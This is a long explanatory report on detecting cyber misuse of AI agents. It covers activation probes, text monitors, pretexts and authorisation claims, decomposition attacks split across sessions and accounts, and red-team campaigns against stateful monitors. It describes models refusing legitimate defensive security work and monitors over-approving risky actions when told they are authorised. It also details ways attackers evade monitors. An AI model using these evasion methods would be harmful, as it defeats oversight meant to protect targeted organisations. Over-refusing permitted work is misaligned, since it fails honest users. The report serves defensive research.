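Reflection AI designed its Iris Cyber Probe, published in November 2026, to locate the harmful step. The probe has about 350,000 parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and runs on Beam, which has about 500 billion. At every token, the probe condenses the 5,120 activations from one layer into 64 numbers and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers that it has kept since the session began. It then converts the memory into a harm score between 0 and 1.

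The memory lets the score for the current token depend on what the probe registered earlier, and the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the session. The memory seems to help, since a comparable probe without it caught 83.3 percent of harmful passages in the main test, ten percentage points fewer than Iris.

To produce the labels, a language model first divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a language model acting as judge worked through a fixed series of policy questions, using only the session up to that point. If an answer was uncertain, the judge moved to a more specific question or followed both branches. It labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. The training set contained 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 sessions, and about 22 percent of them were harmful.

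The researchers tested whether labeling each chunk was worth the effort by training otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on one label per session. They measured performance at low false-positive rates on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the best-matched pair for finding harmful requests, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.90 and the session-trained one 0.64. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. A developer that only wants to know which sessions to investigate could therefore label whole sessions, which takes less work.

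#### Results on the main test

The test set consisted of 6,282 sessions that the probe had not seen, and 2,828 of them contained some harm. About half the sessions came from deployment and the rest from simulated attacks and outside suppliers. The researchers set each detector's thresholds on a separate validation set, so that at most 5 percent of the harmless sessions there received even one flag. These were the results on the test set at that setting:

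| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 (text) | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (text) | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (text) | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

Iris caught 20 percentage points more of the harmful chunks than Kimi K3, but only 1.5 points more of the harmful sessions, so its advantage at this setting is mostly in locating harm within a session. That is useful to a developer that wants to stop one command and let the agent continue, but much less useful to one that reviews whole sessions afterwards. Iris's lead over Kimi K3 on sessions was larger at a stricter setting, which allowed flags on only 1 percent of harmless validation sessions. There, Iris caught 80.2 percent of the harmful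 sessions, GLM-5.3 Flash 73.3 percent and Kimi K3 64.9 percent.

The text monitors performed worst on the agent's side of the conversation. Kimi K3 caught 84.9 percent of harmful requests but only 67.5 percent of the chunks in which the agent gave harmful help. Iris caught 94.7 and 92.4 percent, respectively.

Iris also flagged more of the harmless chunks, which accounts for some of its lead. Most of these false alarms were in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, where Iris flagged 21 percent of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8 percent in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read a selection of the disputed chunks, many appeared harmful, so some may have been mislabeled. Iris still led when the researchers compared the detectors at equal false-positive rates of up to 10 percent, scoring 0.884 to Kimi K3's 0.781 on the same scale as before.

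A more serious problem is that the same language-model procedure labelled both the training set and the test set, so the test partly measures how well each detector reproduces that procedure's judgements. Iris was trained on a million of the procedure's labels, while the text monitors were general-purpose models given a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. A text classifier trained on the same million labels might have done much better than those monitors, but the study did not include one. The results show that a small probe can learn a detailed policy well, but not that activations are a better source of information than text.

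More data would probably improve the probe further, since its accuracy was still rising at a million chunks. The kind of data matters too. At the stricter setting, Iris caught 92.1 percent of harmful sessions from simulated attacks but only 72.7 percent from deployment. Adding deployment and supplier data to the training set, without making the set larger, raised its score for finding harmful chunks in those two sources from 0.698 to 0.836. A developer that trains and tests its probe only on simulated attacks will probably overestimate how well it works in deployment.

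#### Ordinary coding and isolated requests

The harmless validation sessions were deliberately challenging and looked much more like attacks than most customers' work does. The researchers therefore ran Iris, with its thresholds unchanged, on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations with coding agents. It flagged 18 sessions (0.56 percent), and 3 at the stricter setting. In a service with millions of sessions, the share of flags that are false alarms would also depend on how rare misuse is.

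All three text monitors did better here. At the same 5 percent setting, Kimi K3 flagged one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three and GLM-5.3 Flash none. They had an easier task, because they judged each session as a whole or in a few large parts, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token, and the longest session had about a million tokens. Still, the result suggests that a text monitor placed behind the probe could clear most of its false alarms on ordinary coding. If Kimi K3 were that monitor and could veto the probe, the cascade would catch at most 72.7 percent of harmful chunks at the thresholds above. To catch more, the developer would need to lower the monitor's threshold or, as in the Gemini cascade, let the probe's highest scores stand.

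Text monitors also did somewhat better on isolated requests. The researchers tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, a set of tests published by Meta. At the 5 percent setting, Iris caught 78.7 percent of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7 percent of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5 percent and flagged 2.9 percent. Over the range of false-positive rates below 10 percent, all three text monitors scored slightly higher than Iris (0.877 to 0.893, against 0.867). Iris was trained mainly on long agent sessions, and a single question provides little information for its memory to use.

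Its recall is also about 15 points lower here than on the main test, which is a reason for caution about the 93.1 percent figure. Part of the drop may come from differences in which requests Meta and Reflection AI consider harmful, since developers disagree about how to classify some tasks.

#### Attacks that had already succeeded

The researchers then checked whether Iris would have caught successful jailbreaks. The security company Gray Swan had used its automated attacker, Shade, against Beam and its existing safeguards. Shade made 15,507 attempts to get 88 kinds of harmful behaviour and succeeded 1,282 times (8.27 percent). The researchers replayed these successes with Iris switched on. Iris flagged 1,195 of them by the end of the response, nearly all before the answer began. It missed the other 87, which were 0.56 percent of all attempts.

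The improvement is smaller when counted by behaviour. Shade succeeded at least once with 77 of the 88 behaviours before the probe was applied, and 16 still had at least one unflagged success afterwards. An attacker who can retry needs only one method that works, so the 16 may be a better guide to the remaining risk than the 0.56 percent.

Shade also chose its attacks to beat Beam's other safeguards, without feedback from Iris, so it could not learn which wording kept the probe's score low. A real attacker would notice when the service stopped a session and would try something else. Kramár and colleagues found that their own probes helped little against attackers who adapt. The replay therefore shows how Iris handles attacks designed without it in mind, and Iris would probably detect a smaller share of a persistent attacker's attempts.

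#### Running cost

Iris needs roughly 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. By the study's rule of thumb, Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion for each new token it reads, some 300,000 times as many. The actual slowdown is larger than the added arithmetic alone would cause, because the system also has to move the activations to the probe and hold back each token until its score arrives.

The researchers measured this with Beam running on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of the four processors, the system produced 4.8 percent fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, the system produced 0.6 percent fewer tokens per second.

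The second figure does not account for the extra processor. Five processors produced 99.4 percent of the output of the original four, so each was about 20 percent less productive. Sharing is therefore the better choice for a developer short of processors, unless one dedicated processor can score the traffic of several copies of the model, which the study did not test. Users would notice little difference in speed. The median response took 3.16 seconds without the probe, 3.50 with the dedicated processor and 3.72 with the shared one.

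## Recognising manipulative framing

Users can mislead a text monitor by describing harmful work in innocent terms, which is how Kimi K3 missed the destruction of billing data. Innocent wording may also lower a probe's score, because the activations reflect that wording. Safeguards teams therefore look for signs that a description is false, and judge the agent's actions as well as the user's description.

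### Signs of a disguised request

The most familiar sign of manipulative framing is a claim of permission that nobody in the conversation can check, like the one GTG-1002 used. Honest penetration testers make the same claim, so it is weak evidence by itself.

A stated purpose that does not fit the target or the actions is a sign of manipulative framing. Someone who says he is practising for an exam should be working on a practice system. If the tool results show a hospital's live patient portal, either the story is false or he has made a serious mistake, and the agent should stop in either case. The actions can also go beyond the stated purpose, such as when a check for weak passwords ends with the agent copying people's mail.

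Agents have to examine the target to notice a mismatch, and they often don't. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight models a set of web-security tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task when a harmless dummy server answered at a real organisation's address, but refused none when the researchers planted the flaws inside real production websites. Agents examined the target, recognised it as a live system and refused in only 18 of 800 runs on the real sites. All eight models are older than the current generation.

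Jones and colleagues want agents to establish what a target is, for example from its security certificate and page content, before deciding whether to help. Agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, and would always allow attacks on practice targets. The decision on any other target would depend on context, and they acknowledge that most security work falls into this last group.

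Another sign is a user who is refused and tries again with a new story. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find flaws on a compromised system. When Gemini refused, the attacker posed as a contestant in a capture-the-flag competition, a game in which players break into practice systems, and Gemini helped. According to Google, the attacker kept using this story for several weeks. An Iranian state group that was refused while researching malware posed as a student with a university project.

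Honest users also retry, especially when a false positive has interrupted them, so the developer needs to compare the retry with the original request. An honest user may narrow the task or add a verifiable fact. A retry is more suspicious when the user's explanation changes completely but the requested output stays the same.

Harmful work can also be presented as routine maintenance, as it was with the billing data, so a task's effect is a better guide than its description. A backup that goes to a server outside the company, or a clean-up that also deletes the backups, does more than the stated job requires.

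*TRACE* (2026), a method for judging whole conversations, includes a rating scale that helps with both retries and false maintenance. One level covers conversations that are heading towards harm but whose latest request is still safe to answer. The next covers disguised requests, where a natural and helpful answer would itself be harmful. Because a disguise doesn't change what the model has to produce, a monitor can ignore the story and assess what the finished output would do.

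### The weight of an authorisation claim

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a claim of permission should change the estimated chance that a user is an attacker:

odds after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

Suppose 1,000 users ask an agent to test a named company's login page, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, are attackers while the rest are honest. If 40 percent of each group claim to have permission, 380 honest users and 20 attackers make the claim. Attackers are still 5 percent of the users who make it, so the claim should not change the agent's estimate of how likely a user is to be an attacker.

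If 80 percent of attackers claim permission and 40 percent of honest users still do, the ratio is 2, so the claim counts against the user. The odds that a user who makes it is an attacker double to 2 to 19. Attackers are 40 of the 420 users who claim permission (9.5 percent) and 10 of the 580 who say nothing (1.7 percent). If honest users were more likely than attackers to make the claim, it would count in the user's favour.

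The true rates are hard to measure because a developer seldom learns for certain which users were honest. But there is reason to expect the ratio to stay fairly close to 1, because the claim is easy to make. Attackers will adopt it if it gets them help, as the supposed contestant did, and can drop it if it attracts suspicion. Until a developer has measured the rates in its own traffic, the sensible default seems to be to give the bare claim no weight in either direction.

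Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is slightly more generous. Under it, reasons that the model cannot verify may still make a harmless or malicious reading of a request more likely, and a user who lies takes on part of the responsibility for the result. Assigning the user that responsibility is ethically reasonable, but it does little to protect an organisation whose network the user attacks.

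The document also recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse them. The model may also decline if a user's claim would lead to enough harm were it false, even if that user is honest. The decision therefore depends on how much damage an attacker could do with the answer, as well as on the 5 or 9.5 percent in the example.

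Current models respond inconsistently to such claims. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) added four kinds of plausible but uncheckable context, including a defensive job and a client engagement, to 50 security tasks. Three of the five models tested hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without the context, but its rate of helping with safe ones fell from 53.4 percent to between 37.0 and 50.7 percent, depending on the context. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5 percent to between 20.8 and 50.6 percent.

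Monitors can also accept claims of permission too readily. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked eleven models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with verified permission. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 39.5 percent of them when permission wasn't mentioned, and 98.5 percent when it was given a note that the action was authorised. Approval fell to 6 percent when the note attributed the claim to another agent and marked it as unverified.

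That mark often disappears when one model summarises a session for another. Hu passed the marked notes through a summariser and a memory component, and three monitors then approved 57 to 81 percent of the risky actions, against 5 percent or less when the mark was intact. Most of the models were small, but the result still matters to developers that monitor long sessions through summaries, as Anthropic does. Instructing the monitors to reject unverified claims did not reliably help, because some still approved risky actions and others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field that stays attached to the claim, so that a summariser cannot drop it.

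### Evidence that someone can check

A checkable fact is better evidence than a claim because attackers can seldom produce it. A developer can test whether a user controls a domain, for instance, by asking the user to publish a random code there. Suppose that 60 percent of the honest users in the example can do this and 2 percent of the attackers can, perhaps because they have already broken in. An attacker is then one-thirtieth as likely to pass as an honest user, so passing lowers the chance that a user is an attacker from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

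A scope document, in which a client lists the systems a tester may attack, is useful only if the developer can confirm who signed it. Anyone can write one, so perhaps 30 percent of attackers would send a forgery. If the developer confirms the signature with the client, using an address it found independently, the share of attackers who succeed might drop to 2 percent, as with the domain test.

| What the user provides | Honest users (of 950) | Attackers (of 50) | Chance that the user is an attacker |
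|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that both groups make equally often | 380 | 20 | 5.0% |
| A claim that attackers make twice as often | 380 | 40 | 9.5% |
| An unconfirmed scope document | 570 | 15 | 2.6% |
| A confirmed scope document, or proof of domain control | 570 | 1 | 0.2% |
| No proof when the developer asks for it | 380 | 49 | 11.4% |

As the last row shows, failing the test raises the chance that a user is an attacker to 11.4 percent, but 380 of the 429 people who fail are honest. Many of them would be testers whose client controls the domain but has not yet published the code.

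The check also has to come from outside the conversation. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each model to devise a way to test it. Claude declined. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could show only knowledge. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote technical questions, marked the answers themselves and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public information. A skilled attacker can answer such questions about as well as an insider, so a good answer is weak evidence that the user is a developer. Qwen and Mistral said that the new status gave the user no extra access, which is some reassurance. An agent would be much less safe if its software granted permissions based on the model's verdict.

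Even good evidence helps only if the agent uses it properly. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs requests that look identical until the agent learns who is authorised to do what. With that information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98 to 100 percent of the unauthorised requests but completed only 33 to 61 percent of the authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of the authorised requests but refused only 32 percent of the unauthorised ones. In 22 percent of the failures, the model refused because the data was sensitive, without mentioning authorisation. These results support OpenAI's advice to have the customer's own software enforce the scope.

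### Judging the agent's actions

An attacker can easily change the story they tell a coding agent, but the agent still has to take certain steps to do harm. To steal a database, it must get in, read the records and send them somewhere. Monitoring those steps reduces the need to decide whether the user is telling the truth. This works less well for dual-use steps such as scanning.

Decomposition attacks split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. They are hard for any monitor to detect because the harm appears only when the requests are considered together. In *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025), Chen, Joshi and colleagues split harmful agent tasks in this way and tested sequential monitors, which check the accumulated conversation each time a new message arrives. Mixing in unrelated innocent requests made the attacks harder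 to recognise. The monitors checked the stream of user requests and still worked well when they ran on cheap models.

Later systems have tried to track suspicion instead of just rereading the text. *DeepContext* (2026) carries a running memory of risk from one turn to the next, much as the Iris probe does. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far the conversation has drifted, what the model has already disclosed and whether its refusals are softening, and measures how long detection takes. Tracking seems to help, based on a related study by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. A monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught the task, but monitors that were only given more history missed it. None of these methods helps if the monitor sees only one conversation and the user has split the task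 across accounts.

#### The Oxford benchmark

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) of the University of Oxford tested whether monitors flag misuse at the right moment. They compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks by the user. Others contain prompt injection, in which someone else hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may follow it as though it came from the user.

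For each harmful transcript, the researchers defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, but the window opens at message 25, when it commits to sending the email to a company's staff, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that still looked innocent, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. The median window was 10 messages long for decomposition and 2 for injection.

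The benchmark also uses AUC (area under the curve), which ignores timing. It is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for four set-ups, all running on the model Gemma 4. The timing columns show the share of harmful transcripts first flagged inside the window, at settings that flagged at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

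| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: flagged in the window | Injection: AUC | Injection: flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest agent message; judges the action | 0.904 | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| The whole conversation; judges the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 17% | 0.521 | No usable setting |
| The whole conversation; judges the latest action | 0.952 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
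| Quotations that a first model picks out; judges those | 0.953 | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |

The monitor that judged intent did no better than chance on injection, and its false-positive rate never fell below 63 percent. This is largely because the agent in the harmless injection transcripts reads the same malicious instruction but ignores it, so the alarming text appears in both groups and only the agent's actions differ. That design favours monitors that judge actions, but it also resembles real security work. An analyst's session may be full of malware and fraudulent emails that the agent examines but doesn't act on, and a monitor that reacts to the text would keep interrupting her.

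For decomposition, judging actions gave a slightly lower AUC than judging intent (0.952 against 0.960) but better timing. The timing was better mainly because the intent monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which counts as too early. After adjusting for this, Pramod and colleagues found the two comparable.

All the monitors timed their flags badly on decomposition. Even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts, and choosing the thresholds on the test data somewhat inflated the timing results. Nearly all the mistimed flags came early, often on preparatory steps. A developer that stopped the session at the first flag would therefore usually have prevented the harm, but often before having clear evidence. Developers have good reason to watch a session more closely after an early flag, but the flag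 is a poor basis for accusing the user.

The monitors also often flagged sessions in which the agent refused. The researchers changed copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. Stopping such a session achieves little because the agent has already refused, but the developer may still want to record that the user asked for something harmful.

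One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tool results, and language models labelled where harm began. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message 67.5 percent of the time. The benchmark covers many kinds of agent task besides coding, and the main tests did not include attackers who adapt to the monitor. The researchers warn against treating the high AUC figures as proof that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

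### Users who explain themselves

Suspicion of manipulative framing can disadvantage honest users who give context. A tester who describes the client and the purpose of the work, as a colleague would want, may get less help than someone who types a bare command. Opus 5.5 helped less with safe tasks when users gave a reason, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that claiming authorisation made refusals more likely for real defenders.

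Earlier turns in a conversation can also make a model less likely to comply with a request. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 50 ambiguous security requests. The models complied fully 75.3 percent of the time when the request came alone, and 57.8 percent when the conversation contained invented refusals of the same request. The invented refusals barely affected compliance with clearly harmless requests. But when a step-by-step discussion led up to the request, full compliance with harmless requests fell from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200. Honest people often work step by step, so a detector that treats this pattern alone as a sign of decomposition will interrupt some of them.

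An earlier refusal is a particularly poor reason for suspicion. It reflects only the system's own judgement of the first request, so holding it against the second counts the same doubt twice. If the first refusal was a mistake, that mistake then keeps counting against the user. A new story that contradicts the user's earlier one is a better reason for suspicion, because it is new evidence.

The Bayesian argument supports the objection for claims made without evidence. A developer that counts such claims against users without measuring how often legitimate and malicious users make them is guessing, and a wrong guess drives away people who explain themselves. Giving the claims no weight would remove that penalty, and the detector could still assess the target and the agent's actions.

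An explanation can also be useful without being proof, because the monitor can compare it with what the agent does. If a user says that a test covers one staging server, a command aimed at the payroll system contradicts that explanation. If 2 percent of honest testers stray from their stated scope by mistake and 40 percent of attackers do so, then 19 honest users and 20 attackers would stray in the earlier example. Straying would therefore raise the chance that a user is an attacker from 5 to 51 percent. Staying within the stated scope proves little, because an attacker can describe a very broad one.

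When the user's explanation is unclear, the monitor can ask a question before it refuses. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor trained to choose among responses ranging from doing nothing, through probing the user's intent, to refusing outright. The paper warns that aggressive intervention makes the assistant refuse too often. The experiment by Abbas and Xu suggests that asking for proof of domain control is more informative than a quiz on penetration testing, which mostly rewards people who know the subject, including competent attackers.

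## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

Each monitor that Pramod and colleagues compared reads a single conversation. If an attacker splits a task among several accounts and combines the answers elsewhere, no single conversation contains evidence that the parts belong together, so making such a monitor more accurate helps little. Anthropic had to piece together GTG-1002's operation from separate sessions.

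In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much attackers gain by splitting a task among agents. The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, had a weak open model direct stronger agents, each given only a fragment of a practice hacking task. The weak model solved none of the ten hard tasks alone, but about 37 percent of them with this help. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially every attack split up within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over many conversations.

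The researchers then built a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts and uses it to judge a new request.

### How the stateful monitor works

Anthropic researchers had already described a system that groups similar conversations in December 2024. The system, Clio, studies how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Brown and colleagues cite it as an example of periodically sorting all past conversations into groups. That suits an analyst reviewing last week's activity, but it is too slow to stop an attack in progress. Brown and colleagues' monitor handles each request as it arrives, in five steps.

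First, a standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the monitor. Most fragments of a distributed attack score too low to justify a refusal, but the system keeps the scores.

Second, another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. To compare two embeddings, the system multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the products. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If a request to read a login log becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a request to check sign-in records becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A request for a cake recipe at (0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0 to both.

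Third, the system assigns the request to a cluster of earlier requests with similar embeddings. It chooses the cluster whose centre, roughly the average of its members' embeddings, is most similar to the request's embedding. If no centre is similar enough, the system creates a new cluster for the request.

Fourth, the system combines weak signals by keeping each cluster's most suspicious excerpts, without duplicates, and summing the highest few scores. Suppose it sends a cluster for review when four excerpts each score at least 0.3 and together reach 1.5. Excerpts from four accounts scoring 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45 would total 1.6 and trigger a review, although none looks alarming alone. A single request also triggers a review if it is very suspicious but not quite enough to refuse.

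A language model reads across accounts only at this stage. It receives the new request, a summary of the cluster and the most suspicious excerpts, each labelled with its session. It then decides whether to allow or refuse the request. Its instructions are to treat offensive steps that recur in different sessions as stronger evidence than steps repeated within one session, and not to refuse merely because people mention vulnerabilities or patching.

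### The cost of comparing requests

The clusters mainly save computation. Suppose a service has stored a million past sessions, and each embedding has 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every session takes a billion multiplications. If the sessions form 5,000 clusters, comparing the request with their centres takes five million, or one two-hundredth as many. Sorting the 5,000 results adds little computation. Regrouping all the sessions from scratch for each new request would take about a million billion multiplications, because the system would compare every session with every other.

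With embeddings of length d, N past sessions and M clusters, the computation per request grows with dN² for regrouping the sessions, dN for searching all of them, and dM for searching just the cluster centres. Searching the centres therefore saves much computation only if M stays well below N. Very broad clusters would keep M small but also mix attack fragments with unrelated work.

Few requests reach the slow step, in which a language model reviews activity across accounts. Brown and colleagues found that about 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, while the rest had to wait for this review.

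### What it caught

The researchers hid distributed attacks among harmless conversations from public records of coding agents and web tasks. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused any request in it. Both monitors used the same model and safety instructions.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
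|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows probably matter most to a developer. The standard monitor had to interrupt about twice as many innocent conversations to catch 85 percent of campaigns.

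The stateful monitor also detected campaigns earlier. At its more sensitive setting, its measured time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent of campaigns. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The researchers counted the full length of each missed campaign as its detection time, so missing fewer campaigns lowers a monitor's measured time.

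Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal gives safeguards too much credit. The developer learns from the refusal that something is wrong, but the attacker may already have most of the work done and may get the refused part from another account or another company's model. The hacker whom Fagerland watched in October 2026 appeared to combine Claude Code with DeepSeek's models, and no single developer could have seen all of a task divided that way.

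Real traffic is harder for the monitor than either test. One of the study's examples has 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. If the monitor refused something in 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations, it would affect about 400 of them, more than the total number of harmful ones. In a service with a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, the same rate would affect about 14,700 harmless conversations a day.

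On a larger service, more innocent requests happen to resemble a given attack fragment. They fall into the same clusters as the fragments, so the fragments stand out less. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows when the background grows very large, but the table doesn't show this narrowing. The gap there is about as wide at 100 to 1 as at 10 to 1.

The background traffic probably also made both monitors look better than they would in real use. The attacks were exercises from hacking competitions, which the researchers chose to treat as forbidden, and the harmless conversations were mainly ordinary software work. A real service has penetration testers, who do the same things as attackers. According to the cross-account model's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work, but the study did not measure how often it blocked security professionals.

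### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people spent two months trying to get attacks past successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, which an outside attacker could not, and they could open new accounts at will. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

The researchers found two weaknesses in the monitor. First, differences in wording could scatter parts of one attack across neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster collected enough evidence. To address this, they had the monitor consult several related clusters for each request. Second, ambiguous excerpts stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept raising false alarms about innocent users. Removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious excerpts reduced these false alarms.

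The monitor flagged 528 of 644 sessions (82 percent) in which the testers tried to mislead the cross-account model with false evidence, such as invented approvals. It also flagged all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation.

The monitor unexpectedly helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to catch. People looking for a jailbreak rarely succeed on the first try, so they try variants of the same prompt, often from new accounts. These variants are grouped into the same cluster, so the reviewing model processes several of them together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation helped only at first.

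This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because six people working for two months on a set list of tasks will repeat themselves more than a thousand unconnected attackers would. Still, repetition is hard to avoid for anyone who works by trial and error. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies storing prompts with a similar example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations in the hope that one works.

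The researchers warn that a determined attacker who carefully disguises each piece can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

### Choosing whose requests to combine

A developer can combine evidence for each account separately or across all accounts. Some of the same researchers had tested combining evidence for each account separately a year earlier, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). They wrote multiple-choice questions, mostly about dangerous biology and some about hacking, that weak models got wrong and well-guarded models refused. With GPT-5 as the guarded model, splitting the questions into harmless-looking parts raised the attacker's success rate to 45.3 percent, from 1.3 percent for direct questions.

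The individual parts of the attack were hard to recognise. Even after training on examples of it, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.76 on them, compared with 0.89 on jailbreak prompts. The researchers then gave the detector a memory for each user. Keeping only the latest prompts worked badly, because attackers could push out the incriminating ones by asking innocent questions. The improved version kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history.

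This raised the trained classifier's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was presumably better at relating the prompts to one another. Mixing in many innocent questions still increased the false positives of every detector tested, and the researchers concluded that decomposition could often defeat stateful defences as well.

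The 2026 results are more encouraging, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them does not show how much the defences have improved. An agent session also gives a monitor far more text to work with than a short question does. The main design change is that the 2025 memory required the developer to trace all of an attacker's prompts to one user, while the 2026 monitor searches for related work under any name.

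Searching everyone's traffic may not reveal whether several accounts belong to one attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical cases in which three accounts each request one piece of a harmful program. In the first, a single attacker controls all three accounts and combines the answers, while in the second, three strangers each need one piece for ordinary work. If the requests, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, anything a monitor calculates from them will also be the same, including suspicion scores, embeddings and activations, so no monitor can use that information to distinguish the cases.

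The researchers also worked out what it costs to block anyway. Suppose an attacker needs three pieces, and innocent users request the same pieces 40, 25 and 10 times. The cheapest way to stop the attack is to refuse the third piece to everyone, which blocks 10 innocent requests. If the developer does this only half the time, it blocks 5 on average and the attack succeeds half the time. In general, for an attacker who makes one attempt and looks like any other user:

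lowest possible attack success = 1 − B/D

Here B is the average number of innocent requests the developer is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Sun and colleagues assembled 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the pieces that make up those tasks. D was 1,998, or 17.5 percent of the innocent requests. A developer willing to block 1 percent of them, about 114, would still let about 94 percent of attacks succeed.

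Sun and colleagues tested a defence that was given the exact piece each request supplied, information no real monitor has. When it kept a separate memory for each account, it stopped none of the attacks that used a new account for every piece. Sharing one memory across all accounts stopped all of these attacks, but the defence then refused about 22 percent of the innocent requests for the same pieces. The researchers also adapted the Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon design, which blocked no attacks at a setting that kept false positives within their limits.

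That is a much worse result than Brown and colleagues reported, largely because the innocent traffic was different. Sun and colleagues matched every attack request with innocent requests for the same thing, so that the two could not be told apart from their text. In Brown and colleagues' study, the fragments kept subtle traces of the overall goal, and little of the background work resembled them. Real services are probably somewhere between the two, but nobody outside those services knows where, because public data does not show which accounts share answers.

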